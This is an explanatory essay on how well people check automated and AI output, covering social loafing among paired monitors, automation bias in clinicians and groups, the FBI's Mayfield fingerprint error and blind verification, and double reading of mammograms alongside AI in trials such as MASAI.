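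People working alone fully checked an average of 112 decisions. Those with a partner checked 85 each, about a quarter fewer. Pairs covered an average of 125 decisions, counting each decision that at least one partner fully checked. If each partner had checked 112 decisions, chosen independently, pairs would have covered about 137.

The difference between the 112 decisions checked by individuals and the 125 checked by pairs was not statistically significant, and Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can cancel the benefit of a second person. That conclusion is a little strong for so few participants. Pairs left 19 decisions unchecked and individuals left 32, which would be a useful improvement if real. But pairs had a clear lead only for about the first eight minutes. People working alone then checked more, and the lead almost vanished, which is discouraging because a working shift is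 much longer than the 48 minutes tested.

Participants' self-reports didn't reveal the loafing. Those with partners knew that they shared responsibility, but they reported about as much motivation as those working alone. An organisation is therefore unlikely to discover that its reviewers are doing a quarter less of the job if it only asks them whether they take it seriously.

The automation never failed, so that study measured how much people checked it, not whether they found faults. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments that measured both. Participants who shared the monitoring, and expected only the team's result to count, found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. The pairs' combined results were no better than those of one person.

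A loss of a quarter exceeds even what Sagan assumed for a second guard, which Bunn thought too pessimistic. Whether such a loss wipes out the gain from a second person depends on how good people are alone. If each partner finds 25% fewer faults than they would alone, and their misses are independent, the results are:

| One person working alone finds | Each partner finds | The pair together finds |
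|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | 70% |
| 80% | 60% | 84% |
| 90% | 67.5% | 89% |
| 95% | 71% | 92% |

Pairing still helps when one person would miss many faults. It makes detection slightly worse when one person working alone would already find nine faults in ten, and organisations would like to choose such people for important checks. Any correlation between the partners' misses lowers the figures in the last column further.

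The same experiments suggest a simple remedy. When participants in pairs expected feedback on their own performance, each monitored about as well as someone working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, an earlier study with a similar task, also found that expecting individual feedback reduced loafing, though its abstract does not report that loafing disappeared. To give such feedback, an organisation has to know what each reviewer missed, which it can learn by seeding errors.

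People may make less effort when they work with a machine, just as they may when they work with other people. The Psychologist describes an experiment in which participants who inspected items alongside a robot looked for defects less attentively than those who worked alone, although they believed that they had taken responsibility for the task. In Skitka's study of people working alone, those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds. This may partly explain why the second student added so little. A person working alone could already rely on the aid as a partner, and both people in a two-person crew could do the same.

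### Groups that receive advice from AI

The Berlin experiments kept partners apart, but in many organisations the people who oversee AI discuss its output and decide together. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared such groups with individuals in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* They recruited 326 people online to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each participant saw a defendant's profile and the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial program that some American states have used for this purpose. Some decided alone, and others discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed.

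Groups followed the program more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, but their accuracy was not significantly different. The benefit of following it when it was right may have cancelled out the harm of following it when it was wrong. In the chat logs, members used the prediction as a starting point for their own opinions and sometimes let it break the tie when they disagreed, which may explain why groups followed it more. Letting the program settle disagreements wastes much of the value of a second person, since a disagreement is a good reason to look at a case again. Groups whose members had more varied styles of thinking relied less on the program but were no more accurate.

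Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, found the opposite pattern, with groups relying on the AI less than individuals did. In the study, 46 master's students solved 19 logic puzzles, with 22 students working alone and the other 24 in six teams of four. A simulated chatbot gave correct advice on the first nine puzzles, to build trust, and then got six of the last ten wrong. AI advice improved both individuals' and teams' results, but discussion with other people helped more.

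Six teams are too few to overturn the earlier result, and two differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. A student who has solved a logic puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, so the group can reject a wrong answer from the AI. Chiang's participants, talking in a chatroom, had no way to prove whether a stranger would commit another crime. The students also wrote down their own answers before they saw the AI's, whereas Chiang's participants saw the program's prediction along with the case. If either explanation is correct, groups are a better defence against bad AI advice when members can demonstrate the right answer, or have committed to their own answers before seeing the AI's.

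*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied quiz teams that received answers from two AI systems. Teams that started with the right answer switched to an AI's wrong one only 1.7% of the time, but this rose above 10% when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time.

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) found a similar effect in individuals who consulted panels of AIs on three tasks. Small panels made people more accurate than a single AI did, but larger panels didn't improve accuracy further. People relied too much on panels that mostly agreed. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people. Agreement between AIs is also weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes.

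### Training, and judging before the AI does

Teaching people about automation bias was the only measure that helped Skitka's students, but a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues shows that a serious problem can remain after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians, who could consult a language model while diagnosing written cases. Bihorac (2026) explains in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* that all of them had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate its answers. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. In one case the AI supported a wrong diagnosis by citing a nerve and muscle test that the physicians had never received.

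Physicians with accurate advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The physicians were free to ignore the AI. The trial shows that knowing about the danger is not enough to avoid it. It doesn't contradict Skitka's result, because everyone took the course and the trial therefore cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

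Another approach is to have people reach their own judgment before they see the AI's. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* tested this in a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers chose a teaching plan and gave a reason for it. Those who judged first were more accurate and less likely to repeat the AI's mistake, and nearly all of the advantage came from cases where the AI was wrong. When the advice was misleading, trainees who saw it first did worse than a group with no AI. Judging first may help because people who have already worked out an answer can compare it with the AI's, which makes it easier to notice when the AI's answer conflicts with the facts of the case.

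The order seems to affect experienced professionals too. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department (DBMI), the researcher Xu reports that both physicians and laypeople deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. The deference was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first.

Judging before seeing the AI's answer takes longer, and the trainee teachers gained little from it when the AI was right. It therefore makes most sense where the AI's errors are serious and hard to spot from its answer alone. It also depends on reviewers making an honest effort at their first judgment. A reviewer who expects to see the AI's answer a minute later can write down a careless guess, and one who can open that answer early can copy it.

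## The Mayfield fingerprint error: experts confirm a computer-suggested match

Fingerprint examiners often start from a computer's suggestions, and at the FBI a second examiner has to confirm every match. In 2004 an innocent man spent two weeks in jail because of a match made this way. The software only ranked fingerprints by similarity and was much simpler than modern AI, but few failures of human checking are documented in such detail. Most of that detail comes from *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, an internal watchdog.

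### Four examiners, one wrong match

On March 11, 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid and killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van and sent images of fingerprints to the FBI through Interpol. The Inspector General's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case* reports that Terry Green, a supervisor at the FBI's laboratory, marked features on one print from the bag and searched the FBI's databases for similar ones. The system listed 20 candidates from its criminal file. On March 16, Green decided that the fourth candidate's print, which belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, was a match. Police had taken Mayfield's prints in 1985, when he was a teenager, over a car burglary charge that a court later dismissed. Following normal practice, Green did not compare the remaining candidates.

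Green's unit chief, Michael Wieners, had already glanced at the two prints on the screen and told him the comparison looked good. Wieners chose John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years of experience, to verify the match. Massey, who knew Green's conclusion, waited for Mayfield's original inked prints and confirmed the match on March 19.

Wieners then discussed the result with both men. The upper left part of the Madrid print did not fit Mayfield's finger and gave Wieners "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted Green's explanation that a separate touch had left it. Two other examiners looked at the prints informally and also noticed differences. One found the comparison too difficult for the time he had. The other gave the prints back to Green and may have mentioned his concerns in passing.

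The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance the same day. On April 13 the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. Two days later the FBI's laboratory told its counterterrorism colleagues that it was "absolutely confident", without having asked why the Spanish disagreed. On April 21 Wieners went to Madrid, mainly to explain the FBI's position. FBI agents arrested Mayfield on May 6 as a material witness, which let them hold him without charging him.

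Mayfield's lawyers asked for his release, and the judge ordered an independent examination. The lawyers chose Kenneth Moses, a former crime scene investigator from San Francisco, from three names the FBI's laboratory had recommended. On May 19 Moses testified that the print was Mayfield's, although he called the identification "quite difficult". The same day, the FBI learned that Spanish police had matched the print to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian whose prints they had on file. Mayfield left jail on May 20, and the FBI later apologised to him.

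### Why large databases produce close non-matches

The FBI's databases held the fingerprints of more than 47 million people. According to the Inspector General's *Background for the Office of the Inspector General's Analysis of Fingerprint Issues*, the software compared the features an examiner had marked on a print against millions of stored prints and returned the 10 or 20 that scored highest. It returned a list even if the person who left the print was not in the database, in which case every candidate was wrong.

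A search of this kind is much more likely to turn up a misleading print than a comparison with a suspect whom detectives found in some other way. Suppose that one print in 100 million is similar enough to a particular crime-scene print to fool an examiner, though it comes from someone else. If the examiner compares the ten fingers of one innocent suspect, the chance of meeting such a print is about one in ten million. If the software searches 100 million prints, the chance that at least one of them is that similar is:

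1 − (1 − 1/100,000,000)^100,000,000 ≈ 63%

The software is also likely to rank this print near the top of the list. In the Mayfield case, the software worked as its makers intended.

Ken Smith, an examiner who investigated mistakes for the profession's certification board, told the Inspector General that he had seen 25 to 30 wrong identifications in 14 years, and that all but one came from computer searches. Such searches produced only a minority of the FBI's own identifications, so they caused much more than their share of errors unless local police relied on them far more than the FBI did. The FBI has since adopted a more accurate matching program, and Knorr and Davis report in *Next Generation Identification system* that FBI examiners now compare fewer candidates per search. Police who use facial recognition on large photo collections face the same hazard. EU law requires two people to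 confirm a biometric match for some uses.

Mayfield's and Daoud's fingerprints were alike. Green listed 15 features that the Madrid print shared with Mayfield's, and other FBI examiners later used ten of them to identify Daoud, according to the *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes*. The other five were not on Daoud's finger. They were in blurred parts of the Madrid print, and Green had marked none of them before he saw Mayfield's prints. He apparently saw them in the blur because he had seen them in Mayfield's clear print, a mistake the Inspector General calls circular reasoning. Unlike the trainee teachers who judged before seeing an AI's advice, Green had no earlier written analysis of his own, because the FBI did not require one.

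### The dispute over what went wrong

In June 2004 the FBI gave a panel of seven outside fingerprint experts two days to work out the causes of the error. The panel concluded that knowledge of Green's verdict had "tainted" the examinations by Massey and Wieners. Several members thought nobody in the laboratory expected a verifier to disagree. The panel recommended blind review, which fingerprint examiners call blind verification.

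The Inspector General, who had more time and more documents, was more cautious and "did not find sufficient evidence to conclude" that the FBI's procedures had discouraged Massey from disagreeing. Massey did not depend on Green for assignments or promotions, had chosen to wait for the original prints, and had a reputation for making up his own mind. Massey also refused to be interviewed and had kept no notes, so there was little evidence either way. Wieners admitted that his respect for Green and Massey had biased him, but he was not the official verifier.

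The Inspector General gave particular weight to the fact that Moses, an outsider with no FBI colleagues to please, made the same mistake. This argument is weaker than it looks because Moses knew the FBI's conclusion while he worked. He later explained that eight matching features had shifted his mind "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His error shows that an examiner could get this print wrong without pressure from colleagues, but it does not show that knowing the FBI's verdict had no effect on him.

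Moses's explanation does support the view that the print would have been hard for anyone. He had never seen or read of two people whose prints shared eight features, and many American laboratories treated eight as enough for an identification. Examiners who all learned the same rule of thumb are prone to the same error on such a print.

The laboratory's other cases are the best evidence that verification was weak. Examiners told the Inspector General that verifiers hardly ever refused to confirm a match. Wieners had not had to settle any such dispute since he became unit chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. If a verifier did refuse, a supervisor could pick another one, and no policy required anyone to record the refusal.

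The Inspector General noted that careful first examiners could also explain this record. But examiners don't agree with themselves that often. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners after about seven months and found that they repeated only 89.1% of their identifications. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive". At that rate, independent verifiers would refuse about 109 matches in every 1,000. The test used difficult prints, and the FBI's examiners may have settled some disagreements before they reached Wieners, but these differences would have to explain nearly all of the gap.

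### When ignoring your own evidence is sensible

Wieners doubted part of the match but went along with it because two people he respected had already agreed. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch used a model of information cascades to show how this can happen even when everyone is rational. People in the model can see earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them.

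Suppose half of all pairs of prints are true matches, and each reviewer's own examination is correct 80% of the time. The first reviewer's examination points to a match, so the odds of a match are 4 to 1, and she says "match". The second reviewer's examination also points to a match, which raises the odds to 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, and he agrees.

The third reviewer's examination points to a non-match, and on its own would put the chance of a match at only 20%. But she can infer that the first two examinations both pointed to a match, because the second reviewer would have followed his own evidence if it had conflicted with the first verdict and left him evenly torn. Those two examinations give odds of 16 to 1 in favour of a match. Her contrary evidence divides those odds by four, leaving 4 to 1, or 80%. If she wants to be right as often as possible, she should ignore her own examination and say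 "match". The fourth reviewer knows she would have said this whatever she saw, so he learns nothing from her verdict. He faces the same odds as she did and should also say "match", as should everyone after him.

For prints that do not match, the first two reviewers both wrongly say "match" with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, and everyone after them repeats the mistake. Three reviewers working blind would all make this mistake 0.8% of the time, and four would do so 0.16% of the time. With four reviewers, seeing the earlier verdicts makes a unanimous mistake 25 times as likely.

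The third reviewer's choice is sensible for her but bad for the laboratory. Her verdict is her best guess given everything she knows. A verifier who reports only her own findings will be wrong more often, but she will be far more useful to the laboratory, which asked for a verifier to learn what another examination would find.

Wieners resembles the third reviewer in this example, as do the two colleagues who noticed differences but did not pursue them. Massey does not, because he came second, and in the model a second reviewer speaks up if his own evidence contradicts the first reviewer's conclusion. Massey probably thought he saw a match himself. The model also assumes that reviewers make independent mistakes, whereas all of these examiners looked at the same misleading pair of prints.

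A simple cascade story also fits poorly with the response of the Spanish police, who knew the FBI's verdict and still rejected it. Their examiners found seven features that seemed to match Mayfield's print, but could not explain the differences. The Spanish may have been divided for a while, since an FBI official in Madrid wrote on May 7 that some of them agreed with the FBI.

In the model, one well-informed dissenter can end a cascade, because everyone knows that the cascade rests on the evidence of very few people. The Spanish dissent did not have that effect on the FBI's laboratory. The Inspector General blamed both the laboratory's overconfidence in its examiners and what agents had since learned about Mayfield, a Muslim who had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case. Wieners conceded that the laboratory might have re-examined the match more sceptically if the suspect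 had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising.

### Experiments on what examiners are told

In 2006, the psychologist Itiel Dror and his colleagues David Charlton and Ailsa Péron used the Mayfield case to test whether context sways fingerprint examiners. They gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in a real case years before. They told each examiner that it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched to Mayfield, but asked them to ignore this and judge only the prints. Three now said the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one still saw a match.

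If examiners normally change about 11% of their identifications, as in the retest by Ulery and colleagues, the probability that at least four of five would do so by chance is less than 1 in 1,000. So the effect was probably real, despite the tiny sample. But the context pushed these examiners away from a match, while in the Mayfield case it pushed examiners towards one.

Dror and Charlton also gave six examiners eight pairs of prints each, taken from the examiner's own old cases. Half of the pairs came with context, such as that the suspect had confessed. Examiners changed four of 24 decisions with context and two of 24 without. This is weak evidence that context changed their decisions, because if examiners change a tenth of their decisions anyway, four or more changes in 24 would occur by chance about one time in five.

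Glenn Langenburg and colleagues tested verification more directly in 2009 by telling some examiners what an earlier examiner had concluded. Experienced examiners became more cautious, giving fewer definite answers and fewer wrong ones than a control group. Novices were more likely to follow a wrong suggestion. The result is only partly reassuring about experts, because people in an experiment may suspect that the suggested answer is deliberately wrong, while an FBI verifier in 2004 had almost never seen a colleague's match turn out to be wrong.

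### How the FBI adopted blind verification

The *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses* supported blind verification as a way to make checks more thorough, although the Inspector General had not found that verification caused the error. The FBI's reviewers had proposed one blind check per case report, with decoy prints mixed in. The Inspector General objected that verifiers would recognise the blind check and could relax during the others, and preferred to add non-matching decoys, a form of seeded error, to a small share of all verifications. A verifier could then never assume that somebody had already found a match.

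The Inspector General also objected to the FBI's practice of treating a verifier's refusal to confirm a match as a dispute to resolve, and suggested having new examiners start over instead. Under the FBI's practice, the first examiner might talk the verifier into agreeing.

By 2011 the FBI had adopted a narrower version, according to the Inspector General's follow-up, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011). The laboratory dropped the decoys because they took too long to prepare. It requires blind verification when a case contains only one conclusion about a print, whether that is a match, an exclusion or "inconclusive". Because any of the three can lead to a blind check, the verifier can't assume that the first examiner found a match. A single match, like Mayfield's, gets both a blind check and an ordinary one, in which the verifier knows the first examiner's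 conclusion.

A supervisor picks the blind verifier from a different team and supplies unmarked photographs. Gische adds in *The Madrid Fingerprint Error* that the verifier does not learn who the first examiner was or anything about the case. All examiners must now record what they see in a crime-scene print before they look at a suspect's, which guards against circular reasoning.

Concentrating blind checks on single conclusions is a reasonable compromise. If two different prints from a crime scene both point to the same person, both would have to be close non-matches for that person to be innocent. A laboratory could make every check blind, as some breast-screening programmes do with mammograms, but the FBI wanted to avoid slowing its casework.

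The Inspector General found some evidence that behaviour had changed. Every examiner interviewed for the follow-up had disagreed with a colleague at least a few times, which would have been extraordinary in 2004. They also said that nobody had pressured them to agree, though the laboratory still expects two examiners who disagree to try to settle the matter through discussion.

It is harder to tell whether the checks catch more errors. The FBI said in 2011 that it had issued no report with a known fingerprint error since the Mayfield case, but the Mayfield match was not a known error either until the Spanish police found Daoud. Soon after the case, other examiners who did not know the original conclusions reviewed 16 older database matches and confirmed them all. That result is encouraging, but even if 17% of such matches were wrong, a sample of 16 would contain no errors about one time in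 20. Decoys would have given the FBI a much better measure of how many errors the checks catch.

### What a blind second examiner would catch

Researchers have estimated this with black-box studies, which record examiners' answers without studying how they reach them. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) was the first large one. Each of 169 examiners received about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744, of which 520 pairs came from the same finger and 224 from different fingers. The researchers chose the 224 from difficult results of searches of the FBI's database, to imitate the hazard that had misled Green.

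Examiners wrongly declared a match in six of 4,083 comparisons of different fingers, or about 0.1%. They wrongly excluded a match in 7.5% of comparisons of the same finger, and 85% of examiners did this at least once. No two examiners made the same false match, so a blind second examiner would have caught all six.

A second examiner would have caught most of the wrong exclusions but missed some, because examiners often made this error on the same prints. In one case, 15 of 18 examiners wrongly excluded a pair in which the suspect's print was badly distorted. The FBI requires verification of every match but not of every exclusion, so wrong exclusions get less checking even though they are more common than wrong matches and more likely to be repeated by another examiner.

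*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025), the most recent large study, found a similar pattern. It tested 156 examiners on prints from the FBI's newer and larger database. To and Cuellar (2026) explain in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* that each examiner received 80 pairs from different people and 20 from the same finger, and did not know the proportions. Examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.2% of responses to pairs from different people, and again nobody repeated another examiner's false match, but other examiners repeated 15% of the wrong exclusions. The larger database did not seem to produce more false matches.

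One participant made most of the false matches in the 2025 study, so the finding that nobody repeated a false match is based on the mistakes of very few people. If a few careless people cause most false matches, a second examiner is an excellent safeguard, unless that examiner is careless too.

The true error rate in casework is uncertain. A 2014 study by the Miami-Dade police found false matches in about 3.0% of examinations, and some critics put the figure as high as one in 18, according to Ausdemore's *Review of several false positive error rate estimates for latent fingerprint examination* (2018). *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) argues that these studies cannot give an error rate for the whole profession, because of how researchers recruit examiners and handle missing answers. Most participants in the 2011 study were volunteers, and all knew it was a test.

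The studies also provide little evidence about a coincidence as rare as the similarity between Mayfield's and Daoud's fingerprints. Mayfield's was one of about 1,200 matches that the FBI had made from database searches since 1999, and a set of 224 difficult pairs may contain nothing like it. A blind verifier might have made the same mistake as Green. But Wieners and two of his colleagues had all noticed something wrong with the match, and as the blind verifier, any of them would have had to explain the differences without knowing that anyone had already accepted them.

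## Breast screening: two radiologists, and one replaced by AI

The FBI could not tell how many errors its second examiners caught, because wrong matches are seldom discovered. Second readings of mammograms (breast X-rays) are easier to assess. A cancer that readers miss usually causes symptoms or shows up at a later screening, so researchers can count the misses. In England, they have records of more than a million women.

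The English programme invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. Under double reading, two trained readers, many of them radiologists, each decide from the images whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a small group decides, which is called arbitration. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers want a recall. Double reading is standard in Europe, but a single reader is the norm in the United States, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*.

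### What the second reader adds

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed the records of 1.12 million women from 43 English centres. The first readers wanted to recall 58,863 women, and the centres found cancer in 8,783 of them. With a second reading and arbitration, the centres recalled 45,768 women, 22% fewer, and found 9,656 cancers, 10% more.

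Arbitration matters a great deal to this result because a second reader raises false alarms as well as finding cancers. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) followed 99,013 Dutch screenings in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*. The first readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. The second readers, who did not see the first readers' results, recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers, so 530 more women had further tests without a cancer diagnosis.

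These figures may slightly overstate the benefit of double reading. The first readers knew that a colleague would look at the same images, and they might have worked differently alone. The cancers that only the second reader found also tend to be smaller and of lower grade, and some might never have caused harm.

Counts by Cooper and colleagues show that even blind readers are far from independent. Among the 382,490 women whose second reader was blind, the first readers flagged 3,066 of the cancers that screening found, and the second readers missed 129 of those, or 4.2%. The second readers also found 289 cancers that the first had missed. If their errors were independent, the second readers would also have missed 4.2% of the cancers the first readers missed, or only about 13. But 724 women in this group who were not recalled were diagnosed with cancer within three years. Many of those tumours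 probably grew after the screening or did not show on the images, and arbitrators may have dismissed some that one reader had spotted. Even if only a tenth were visible and missed by both readers, that would be more than five times the number independence predicts. Second readers are good at catching cancers that a colleague happened to overlook, but much less good at catching those that are hard for everyone to see.

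### When the second reader can see the first verdict

In about two thirds of the English screenings, the second reader could see the first reader's decision. This made second readers more likely to agree with a recall. For women attending their first screening, Cooper and colleagues estimate that second readers agree with 74.7% of the first reader's recalls when they can see the decision and 69.8% when they can't. When the first reader had cleared the woman, seeing the decision made no difference. A likely reason is that first readers clear about 95% of women, so second readers learn very little from a clearance, while a recall is unusual enough to persuade them.

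Copying the first reader's decision to recall a woman can do harm because the case may then bypass arbitration. Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer when the second reader was blind to the first reader's decision, and 20.6% when not. Screening found almost the same share of cancers, 82.4% with blinding and 82.6% without. In England, then, deference seems to cause needless recalls but not missed cancers.

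Centres chose whether to blind their readers, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blind, although they never had an earlier decision to copy. Some of the difference must therefore come from other features of the centres, unless first readers behave differently when they know a colleague will see their decision. Blind reading was also associated with fewer recalls within the six centres that used both methods.

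A Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, summarised by Cooper and colleagues, found a larger effect on cancer detection. Screening caught 83.1% of cancers with blind second readers and 75.5% without. Blinding also raised the recall rate from 2.9% to 3.3%. The programme recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed, so a blind reader's concern was always enough for a recall. This rule increases both the benefit of blinding and the number of false alarms.

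These readers defer to each other less than the verifiers in the fingerprint laboratory, who hardly ever refused to confirm a match. English second readers who could see the first reader's decision still rejected 33% of the first reader's recalls. Disagreement is routine in breast screening and there is a set procedure for handling it, so readers can dissent without having to win an argument with a colleague.

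### Reversing the second reader's pile

Two readers may also miss the same cancers because they tire at the same point. Readers in England examine mammograms in batches of about 35 women, usually in the same order, so both might be tired when they reach a cancer near the end. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested a low-cost remedy, which was to have the two readers work in opposite orders. Their trial covered nearly 1.2 million women at 46 centres and randomly assigned each batch to be read in the same order or in opposite orders.

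Having the two readers work in opposite orders made almost no difference. They found cancer in 0.88% of women when their orders were opposite and 0.87% when they were the same, and they disagreed about equally often. The researchers had hoped to find one extra cancer per 2,000 women, and the trial was large enough for its result to make a gain of that size unlikely.

The remedy failed because the problem it addressed did not appear. A reader was as likely to detect a cancer in the 40th case as in the first. Readers did raise fewer false alarms as they went on, and the share of women they wanted to recall fell from 6.4% at the start of a batch to 4.6% by the 40th case. A batch takes 20 to 30 minutes, so the trial can't rule out tiredness over longer stretches. It does show that an organisation should check why its reviewers' errors coincide before it tries to separate them.

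The job's requirements may also explain why these readers do better than the pairs in the flight simulator and control room experiments. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that each reader must examine at least 5,000 cases a year, compare their results with their peers' results, and take an annual test on a set of mammograms. This gives them the individual feedback that prevented loafing in the Berlin experiments.

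### The MASAI trial

Britain has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and other countries also have shortages, so many screening programmes would like AI to do some of the work of reading mammograms. The only completed randomised trial of this is MASAI, in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned about 106,000 women to either standard double reading or AI-supported screening.

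In the AI group, a program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes. The program also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That averages 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, a reduction of 45%. The actual reduction was 44%, according to ecancer's account of the trial's interim report in *The Lancet Oncology*.

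*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the main results. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for double reading, a statistically significant difference. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This 12% reduction was not statistically significant, and the true effect could range from 35% fewer to 18% more. AI narrowly met the standard the researchers had set in advance, which was to rule out a 20% rise in interval cancers.

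AI increased detection more than it reduced interval cancers. An earlier analysis, summarised in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women at screening with AI and 5.0 without. Screening with AI therefore found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but prevented only about 0.2 interval cancers per 1,000 over the next two years. Most of the extra cancers would otherwise have gone undetected for more than two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, and diagnosing those earlier may help, while others might never have caused harm. Lund University describes the extra cancers as mostly small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes.

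MASAI is strong evidence that a well-designed combination of AI and radiologists can replace standard double reading. It does not show which part of the combination produced the benefit, because the AI both decided which scans got a second reader and influenced what the radiologists looked at.

### Panels that overrule the AI

AI can also replace the second reader entirely, and people then have to settle its disagreements with the remaining radiologist. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists and an AI program each read the mammograms of nearly 55,000 women. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists did not see the AI's results while reading. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, a panel of radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman.

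The panels treated flags from the AI very differently from flags from their colleagues. The first two columns of figures below come from *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The third column is the product of the first two.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Panel recalled | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
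| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | about 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | about 5 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | about 97 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | about 14 |
| Both radiologists and AI | 82.6% | 34.2% | about 282 |

The panels dismissed more than 95% of the flags that only the AI had raised. When only one radiologist had raised the flag, they recalled the woman three times as often but found half as many cancers per flag. Agreement between two radiologists was also weak evidence of cancer. Among recalled women whom both radiologists had flagged but the AI had not, 39 out of 40 did not have cancer. A flag shared by a radiologist and the AI was much more likely to be correct.

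The researchers point out that the AI's flags may rest on signs that are harder for a person to see, so the dismissals don't prove that the panels were prejudiced against it. To learn how often the dismissals were wrong, the researchers needed to see which of those women later developed cancer, and AuntMinnie reported that this follow-up was still to come. The hospital has nevertheless replaced one of its two readers with the AI, according to Imaging Technology News (2024).

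In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took old mammograms from two London centres. They kept the first reader's original decision but replaced the second reader's with a Google program's. Pairs of readers then arbitrated the cases as they would in normal practice. The researchers already knew which women had been diagnosed with cancer in the about three years after their mammograms.

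The arbitrators overruled the AI about 2,400 times. They were right in 2,307 cases and wrong in 93, or about one in 26. Of those 93 women, 13 had cancers that the original screening had caught. The other 80 had cancers that were found only later, so following the AI might have caught them earlier.

Many of these dismissals are understandable. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those the AI had marked the wrong place. In another 20 it had marked the cancer along with other, irrelevant spots. The program gave no reasons for its marks and did not use earlier mammograms, though the readers often could. Arbitrators also had to pick out a few real cancers from thousands of healthy cases.

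Still, arbitration removed most of the extra detections the AI could have added. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 34% of the cancers that would otherwise have waited until the next screening round, compared with 13% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 8.1% and 5.5%. Overall, one reader with the AI was about as accurate as two readers and took an estimated 40% less reading time, even though the number of arbitrations rose by half.

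### Radiologists who follow the AI

The panels trusted the AI too little in some cases, but individual radiologists can also trust it too much. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with invented suggestions presented as an AI's. Inexperienced readers chose the right category in almost 80% of cases when the suggestion was right and in fewer than 20% when it was wrong, according to the Radiological Society of North America. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 45.5%. Because the suggestions were invented, and 12 of the 40 in the main test were wrong, the experiment shows how much a bad suggestion can sway a reader but not how often this happens in a clinic.

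In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten English screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, using a commercial AI program. Each reader read 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, read the same cases with the AI. The AI missed 14 cancers. The median reader caught 71% of these alone but only 39% with the AI, a clear case of omission errors.

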